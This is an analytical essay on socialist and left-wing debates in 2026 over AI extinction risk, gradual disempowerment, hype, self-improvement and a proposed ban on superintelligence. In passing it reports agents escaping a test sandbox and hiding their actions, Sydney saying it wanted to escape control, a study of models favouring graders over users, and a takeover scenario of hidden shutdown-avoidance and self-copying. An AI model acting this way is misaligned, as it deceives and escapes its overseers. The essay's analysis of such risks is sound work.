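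He calls himself a reformer and joins none of them. A reformer holds that AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes have the same causes: competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. One of his examples is the chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to a company that doesn't, just as a company that spends six more months testing a dangerous model may lose the market. If that is right, people who care about either problem should support many of the same laws, and they could have been helping each other for years instead of arguing about which problem was a distraction.

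The causes overlap only partly. A company that faced no competition and answered to an honest regulator might still fail to specify what it wanted from a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to do so reliably. Accountability also works mostly after the harm is done. When a chatbot contributes to a death, parents can sue, which gives the company and its rivals a reason to change their products. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so reform would have to include rules that apply before a company builds a dangerous system. Such rules are less necessary for chatbots, where the law can rely partly on lawsuits.

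### Why economies and governments serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who work in AI safety, consider the same future in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most researchers in their field worry that an AI might seize power, but the paper argues that humanity could lose control even if none does. It starts with the question of why economies and governments serve people as well as they do.

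People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work matters more, though it is less visible. A customer can buy a coffee, even if nobody cares about her, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because an employer needs her work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%.

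AI could replace human labour gradually. Firms that keep people in charge lose customers to faster firms that don't, as Growiec and Prettner also argue. Copying an AI takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to people but hardly at all to machines. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have, so human workers compare even less well with the machine when it arrives. As people earn less, companies have less reason to make what those people need.

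Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this is largely why states built schools and extended the vote. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and tax income from AI companies would not have to worry about refusals. The nearest existing comparison is a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue, taxes its citizens lightly and can ignore them.

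In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick reports that income taxes brought in 48% of US federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36%. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, regards literal extinction as a remote possibility, like a lightning strike. But he expects AI to corrode democracy even if it works perfectly, because people who lose their economic relevance also lose their political relevance.

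Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If machines can create and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another would move the problem from one to the other. If governments taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job, people who used to fund the government would live on its payments. They would depend entirely on its goodwill at a time when it no longer needed their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies would spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

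### When labour's share falls towards zero

Suppose an economy produces £100 a year, of which £60 goes to wages. AI then makes output grow about 15% a year, so it quadruples every ten years, while labour's share halves over the same period.

| Year | Output | Labour's share | Wages | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | 60% | £60 | £40 |
| 10 | £400 | 30% | £120 | £280 |
| 20 | £1,600 | 15% | £240 | £1,360 |
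| 30 | £6,400 | 7.5% | £480 | £5,920 |

Wages rise eightfold in thirty years, and most workers would probably feel that things were going well, but their influence collapses. At the start, companies have to cater mainly to wage-earners, and by the end they can almost ignore them. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wage-earners falls from 60% to 7.5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Workers would notice sooner if growth were slower. If output doubled only every ten years, wages would stay at £60, and if output grew more slowly than that, wages would fall.

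Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get what they need to live. It can happen even while wages are rising, as with Pueyo's family and the price of grain, because the supply of land does not grow with output. Suppose that everyone spends the same proportion of their income on land. Workers can then rent 60% of the land at the start and 7.5% after thirty years. If growing their food takes 10% of the land, they run short after about 26 years, when their wages are six times what they were. They could delay this by spending more of their income on food, as poor people do, but not indefinitely if their share of total income keeps shrinking. They might still be able to afford excellent entertainment, because computing would be cheap.

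The example does not specify who receives the rest of the income. If it goes to human shareholders, people as a whole still receive all the income, and the table describes a transfer from workers to owners. Humanity loses control only if the owners also lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. Financial markets may move too fast for any human investor to follow, and owners who insist on understanding their companies' decisions may lose money to owners who do not. Pueyo's firms without owners are a more extreme version. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not guarantee power in a period of rapid change. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost its position to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and many of them lived very comfortably during their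 decline. The example shows that other people can replace a ruling class, but not that machines could.

The claim that governments look after people because they need them is also only partly true. Many countries treat pensioners generously because they vote, even though they do not work or serve in the army. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was already one when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police its streets. No government has yet been able to do without people altogether, so nobody knows how long the vote would protect people from a government that could.

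### Class, ownership and remedy

Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about "humans" and what humans want, but a Marxist would ask which humans they mean. The owner of a data centre and a dismissed translator are both human, but automation makes the owner richer, at least at first, and the owner will use that wealth to keep automation going. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, but they treat this as a familiar worry and spend more time on the possibility that those few would lose power too. Their account explains why the owners should be afraid, though Marxists better explain why the owners continue anyway.

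Marxists will also dislike the claim that today's economy is "fairly aligned" with what people want, though Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean the economy is just. But in both accounts, ordinary people have power because others need their work. Marx thought they had to organise to use that power, as British workers did to win the Factory Acts. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it operates unnoticed, so people may not notice losing it.

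They disagree most about remedies. The traditional Marxist answer is for the public to own the machines. If the state is the owner, the argument about rentier states applies. A government that owned all the AI would receive nearly all the country's income without needing its citizens for anything, as if it had found an enormous oilfield. Public ownership would end the competition between companies, but people could lose control of the government instead.

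Krist WM expects nothing from markets or states, since both are caught up in competition, and trusts mutual aid instead. Neighbours can get one another through a bad winter by sharing food, but only if they have not been outbid for the land it grows on.

Dyer-Witheford calls for refusal, such as strikes by gig workers, protests by Silicon Valley's own employees, and the use of lasers by demonstrators in Hong Kong and Santiago against the police's facial recognition systems and drones. Refusal would make room for people to govern AI collectively later. Its advantage is that it uses the power workers still have, but by his own account that power is shrinking, so refusal has to come early. In the example above, wage-earners still receive about 42% of all income after five years, but only about 11% after 25.

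Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, using indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such limits as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to evade a limit the more money it costs them, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. A Marxist could fairly object that they describe a problem of economic power but hope to solve it with metrics and better institutions, though the Marxists quoted here have no global plan either.

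### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He finds many feedback loops in both papers, but all of them make matters worse. In his view, the papers treat people as passive, although new machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke power looms, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI in 2023.

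He expects AI to divide societies. People whose livelihoods depend on the industry may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or their independence. Outcomes will also differ between countries. The European Union may cushion the loss of jobs better than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. He therefore thinks a single, smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely.

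Jedlička also points out that a forecast can change what it predicts. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widely believed forecast of obsolescence might instead lead people to prevent it. He calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before the technology exists. One of his examples of how this can happen is Marx, whose predictions of class conflict gave workers' movements a reason to organise.

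Kulveit and colleagues already give part of an answer in their paper. They say that people might not notice what was happening and stop it, because companies would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also say that protest and revolution have always been a last resort, and that automated surveillance and policing could remove it. Jedlička notes this passage but thinks it deals with conflict only in passing.

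Jedlička is right that the scenarios need more politics, and a Marxist would say the same. But resistance can fail. He concedes that the loom-breakers and the farm labourers had little lasting effect, even though their employers and the state still needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when that need has gone. The two views are compatible if the conflict comes early, while strikes can still stop production and police officers can still refuse orders. But Jedlička writes that the decline could go on quietly for years before a sudden revolt, and that suppressing the revolt could leave the authorities stronger than before.

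## The dispute among socialists in September 2026

Jedlička expected the prospect of superhuman AI to disrupt politics before anyone had built it. In September 2026, that prospect divided the socialist press. Within about two weeks, some left-wing writers called the danger of extinction a sales pitch, a technical impossibility and a distraction, while others urged the left to take it seriously. *Jacobin* published two of the opposing articles on consecutive days.

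Until then, much of the left had avoided the subject. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI at the same time.

The summer's news made AI harder to ignore. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face in July were part of a swarm of more than a thousand. OpenAI had put them in a "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and told them to stay off the web. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they got out, worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also reached outside networks during tests.

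Early in September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

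On television Coxon was more careful. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, Wittekindt (2026) quotes him as saying that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. He feared a future AI that makes itself more intelligent.

### Criti-hype

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, first responded on X, where he called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. His Jacobin essay, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (16 September 2026), is more generous. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he argues that their warnings still work as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone must be worth an enormous share of society's money.

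Seymour calls this criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The definition applies whatever the critic's motives. A journalist who writes that a social media company can control people's minds may intend to attack the company, but an advertiser who reads the article will conclude that advertising with the company works.

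The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are probably the best-known critics to treat warnings about AI this way. In *The AI Con* (2025), as Phillips summarises it, they call talk of existential risk a scam. They think AI is elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents facts and citations. Bender and her co-authors had earlier called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string together likely words without understanding them.

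A warning counts as criti-hype only if it exaggerates, so calling it criti-hype doesn't prove it false. Bender and Hanna's argument therefore depends on their claim that AI is weak, and invented citations are poor evidence for that claim. Such citations show that AI is unreliable, but unreliability matters less in some kinds of work than in others. An agent that fails in 99 of every 100 attempts to break into a computer will still get into about ten if it tries 1,000.

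Phillips replied to the critics the day after Seymour's essay appeared. He grants that the left has reason to be suspicious, since Silicon Valley also oversold cryptocurrency and the Metaverse. People have also predicted doom from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, runaway nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider. But Phillips points out that the lesson of the boy who cried wolf is that false alarms make people slower to respond when a wolf comes, not that wolves are imaginary.

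The list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Humanity must have survived every past danger for anyone to be here to review the record. And the Y2K bug did little damage partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. The list does show that intelligent people can be confidently wrong about catastrophe, which is a reason to examine each argument closely.

*An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's newsletter, compares the left's attitude toward AI risk to climate denial and says "the deniers are us". The comparison goes too far because scientists have measured global warming for decades and nearly all agree about its cause, while experts on AI disagree widely about extinction. But both groups question the motives of the people who warn of the danger. People who deny climate change often say that scientists exaggerate it to win grants,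 and no socialist would accept that as an argument about whether the planet is warming.

Blix and Glimmer accept that warnings of doom can be marketing, but think other questions matter more. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, on Blix's website, argues that hardly any of AI's problems would disappear if the hype did, because they come from the political projects that AI serves.

### Whom the warnings serve

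O’Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a broader accusation than Seymour's in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his account, company heads who warn of catastrophe make themselves indispensable, since only they seem able to prevent it. They then point to less careful rivals to justify racing ahead. They also present their own investment decisions as inevitable by saying that the technology is coming whether people like it or not. O’Sullivan writes that they mean "you can't stop us" when they say that nobody can stop progress.

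His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The company's non-profit board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. This shows how little a board with formal control could do against the company's staff and main investor. But because the dispute was about Altman's honesty, it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if its board wanted to stop a dangerous model.

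O'Sullivan is less convincing about regulation. He says the prophecy justifies leaving companies largely unregulated, but he also complains that it led the American government to impose its strictest requirements on the largest models. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation would have been better off keeping quiet about the prophecy.

He also observes that since the mid-twentieth century people have promised that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades. That is close enough to attract investors but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Coxon's warning doesn't fit this pattern, because anyone can check in 2030 whether AI has become as powerful as he feared.

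The industry has prospered while issuing warnings. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes Anthropic as regularly warning of the dangers of AI and then taking in tens of billions of dollars. Sebastian Benthall, who had earlier compared organisations with self-improving machines, noted that September's warnings came just as AI companies were about to offer shares to the public, though his *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) grants that the companies' founders had held such fears for years.

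These facts show that warnings of extinction don't frighten away customers or investors, but not that the warnings attract them. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has also grown very rapidly, while its head, Jensen Huang, dismisses talk of doom. Most customers are paying for work such as writing code, and the possibility that a later model might kill everyone doesn't make that code more useful to them.

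Investors, by contrast, pay for what a company may become. Suppose they value a company at $500 billion because they think it has a 5% chance of building something worth $10 trillion. If a frightening warning persuades them that the chance is 6%, the value rises to $600 billion. But if it also persuades them there is a 20% chance of a government ban, the value falls to $480 billion. On these figures, warnings of doom raise a company's value only if investors expect governments to do little in response.

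A later statement allows a better test of the claim that the warnings are advertising. It came from the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. In the new statement, released on 18 November 2026, the signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

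An organisation that exists to warn of extinction attacked a leading AI company just before its share sale, which would be unlikely if such warnings were merely the industry's advertising. The statement is strong evidence that the movement has interests of its own, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The signers included people who want AI to advance faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, so they must have signed for different reasons. Anthropic's rivals may also gain from the statement.

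Seymour could reply that the statement also advertises Anthropic by portraying it as close to building a machine that improves itself. That is possible, but if he treats both a company's boasts and its enemies' attacks as sales pitches, nothing anyone says about dangerous AI could count against his theory.

Phillips's evidence is that many people who call for precautions have no stake in the industry, and he names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and Britain's AI Security Institute. But Bailey warned about the computer systems that banks depend on, and the institute has turned much of its attention to cyberattacks. These examples support the claim that AI is dangerous, but not that it could kill everyone. Phillips himself says that a reader can doubt extinction and still conclude that the sceptics underestimate AI. To support the claim about extinction, he would do better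 to cite Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who left Google.

Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reverses Seymour's argument about the function of extinction warnings. He is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea that it could may help the movement against big technology companies. Both writers may be right, since the same warning could persuade one reader to buy shares in Anthropic and another to join a protest at a data centre.

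### Do language models have goals?

Seymour also has an argument about the technology. He first summarises the case for extinction. In training, an AI may acquire a goal that nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off, and hide it until it is strong enough to act. It might then copy itself to other computers, seize laboratories or weapons, and pay people to carry out its plans. (This partly answers Nathan Robinson, the editor of the American left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, who had asked on X whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret laboratory.)

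Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that it is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it, with no inner life and nothing that actively persists between uses. Researchers who say that a model wants something are adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had aims because this predicts its behavior. In Seymour's view, believers in doom then forget the "as if" and treat the aim as a real cause that can generate further aims, such as gathering resources.

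He is right that people can describe almost anything as having a goal. They might say a river wants to reach the sea, but if engineers dam it, the water just rises behind the dam. A chess program, by contrast, finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first, and it will sacrifice a queen to win ten moves later. An opponent who assumes the program is trying to win will do better than one who thinks of it as only a function, whether or not the program wants anything. Bostrom's argument depends on goals only in this sense.

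A fixed function also does not prevent a system from pursuing a plan over time. An AI agent runs its language model repeatedly. The model remembers nothing between runs, so each time the agent gives it a record of what has happened so far. On the first run the model may write a plan, on the second it may try the first step and note that it failed, and on the fiftieth it may read its notes and try another route.

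*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), published two months before Seymour's essay, bears directly on whether models pursue goals. It reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for hidden aims. The researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

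Suppose a model is taught that its grader prefers rhyming answers and its users prefer plain prose. If training had given the model only a set of habits, learning this about the grader should make no difference, because the model was never rewarded for rhyming. If it starts to rhyme, it is using what it has learned about the grader to choose a new way of satisfying it. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. A thermostat does nothing similar, so the model's behavior is more flexible than Seymour's comparison allows.

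The experiment doesn't show whether o3 has an inner life, or that a model will resist being switched off or try to gather power. The versions studied also lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. Seymour could add that people designed the grading, so the model still reflects human purposes. But if it satisfies the grader at the expense of the people it is supposed to help, it reflects those purposes badly and is misaligned, though on a small scale.

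Marxists also disagree about what language models are. Villarreal, in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, thinks many language models are subjects, with experiences and an ideology. He relies on the French Marxist Louis Althusser's idea of interpellation, in which society makes people who they are by addressing them in a certain way. In Althusser's example, a policeman shouts "hey you" and the person who turns round becomes a suspect.

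Villarreal believes that a chatbot's instructions do the same. Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot, Sydney, hidden instructions about who it was and how to behave. After a *New York Times* reporter explained the psychological idea of a "shadow self" to it, Sydney declared its love and said it wanted to escape its engineers' control. Villarreal thinks the conversation called up a pattern from human writing and made it part of who Sydney was, rather than uncovering a secret personality. Microsoft responded by instructing the chatbot not to discuss itself.

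Villarreal counts the text that a model receives as its experience, which assumes much of what he wants to prove. But his example is a problem for both sides. A system that takes on whatever role a conversation suggests is less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser, and its makers can't be sure what it will do when somebody suggests a dangerous role.

### Can AI improve itself?

Sebastian Wittekindt writes for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation. He thinks the argument for extinction risk depends entirely on recursive self-improvement, the danger Coxon described on television. In this process, AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same faster. Wittekindt calls this "an impossibility" on the basis of today's technology.

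Wittekindt's reasons start from scaling laws. In the late 2010s researchers found that they could steadily improve a model by making it larger and training it on more data, but this required data and computing power to grow exponentially, by factors of ten, a hundred or a thousand. Companies have already used nearly all the writing they can find, and Anthropic has scanned and destroyed millions of printed books to get more. In his view, the models' abilities come from humanity's collective knowledge, which a few monopolies have taken without paying.

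This is a serious argument about how hard further progress will be. But the pace of self-improvement depends on how fast research becomes harder relative to how fast AI speeds it up. Suppose the next major advance takes 12 months and each advance doubles the speed of research. The table shows how many months each advance would take if the work required also grew each time.

| Growth in work per advance | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
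|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

If the work needed for each advance grows by half each time, progress keeps accelerating, and an endless series of advances would take only four years. In practice, shortages of chips or electricity would slow progress first. If the work triples each time, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly. Scaling laws are a reason to expect the work to grow quickly, but they don't show that it must grow faster than AI can speed up the research, since an AI could also discover training methods that need less data or computing power. Reinforcement learning already reduces models' dependence on human writing by letting them learn from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly.

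Google DeepMind published relevant evidence a month after Wittekindt's article. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code but Google had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, although its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

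That last figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without transforming research. Automating 12% of the changes makes the work only about 14% faster if the rest take people as long as before. If AI also halves the time people spend on the rest, the work goes more than twice as fast. But faster coding doesn't shorten the experiments that researchers have to wait for.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). His statement may be compatible with the October one if he meant only that AI now helps to build its successors, which the October figures also show. If he meant that progress is accelerating, either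 the situation changed within weeks or one of the statements is misleading. The October statement deserves more weight because it includes measurements.

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used in his model, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

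Wittekindt's word "impossibility" is too strong, since AI is already contributing to better AI. His claim that bottlenecks restrain the process fits Google's October figures well. Neither those figures nor the forecast can show whether the bottlenecks will remain, because a trend can stay steady until people are no longer needed at some crucial step, and an estimate from one laboratory may not apply to others. Even if the bottlenecks disappeared, whether extinction followed would also depend on what the resulting systems pursue and whether anyone could stop them.

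### Present harms and the proposed ban

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic accepts that rogue agents and superintelligence deserve attention, but he calls the two camps' debate about extinction largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm. He attributes this harm to institutions rushing to use a technology full of errors.

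Marcetic cites a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to prepare a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report included a false claim, generated by the chatbot, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had taken off when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also blames AI for deaths in war. He writes that American officers choosing targets in Iran trusted Maven, a system made by Palantir, to catch errors in their intelligence, and that an attack killed scores of schoolgirls.

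The ship is an odd example for someone who wants to talk less about extinction, since Marcetic says that a war between the United States and China could become nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. His story shows that AI might contribute to such a catastrophe without being intelligent or having a goal of its own, a danger that Bostrom's argument leaves out. The two dangers also need different remedies. Officials prevented the disaster by checking a report, but checking would be much less reliable against a system that could anticipate the checks and deceive the people making them.

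To compare such dangers, Benthall defines risk as the probability of a hazard (H) multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it (E) and by its vulnerability (V), or R = H × E × V. If a street has a 1% chance of flooding each year, its houses are worth £10 million and a flood would destroy a fifth of their value, the risk is £20,000 a year. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction choose the largest possible exposure, every human life until the sun burns out, but describe the hazard only as "AI".

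His complaint is fair when applied to Hubinger's 10%, which combines many possible events, but less fair to Bostrom, who specified a powerful system with the wrong goal. The formula also doesn't support Marcetic's order of priorities by itself. A hazard that is a hundred times less likely can still pose the greater risk if it threatens more than a hundred times as many people, so ranking hazards requires estimating their probabilities.

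*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in *Current Affairs*, takes a position that does not depend on those estimates. It leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, and asks why governments let "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the future. It uses the companies' own warnings against them, since people who believe their product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone have no business making it, even if they are mistaken about the danger.

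Seymour describes the companies' reply that if careful people don't build the technology, careless people will. Marx's mill owner could have said the same about shortening the working day, and the answer then was a law that applied to every mill. The companies' reply is a reason for one company not to stop alone, but it isn't a reason to oppose a ban that stops all of them. A national ban would leave foreign companies free to continue, which is why Sanders and Casar also want international treaties.

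They unveiled their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

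The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Officials would find both parts of this definition hard to apply. AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks, so officials would need to decide which tasks count. They would also have to recognise a system capable of destroying humanity before anyone had finished building it.

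Socialists who doubt that superintelligence is possible could still support the bill. If Seymour is right, the permanent ban would forbid something that nobody can build, while the pause would restrain companies he already distrusts. O'Sullivan wants developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and wants international limits on the most dangerous research, and the bill moves towards both. It is less useful for Marcetic's purposes, because federal approval of a chatbot would not stop a military analyst from believing its output. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation*, another American left-wing magazine, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively, but a sceptic could support the regulation without sharing the fear.
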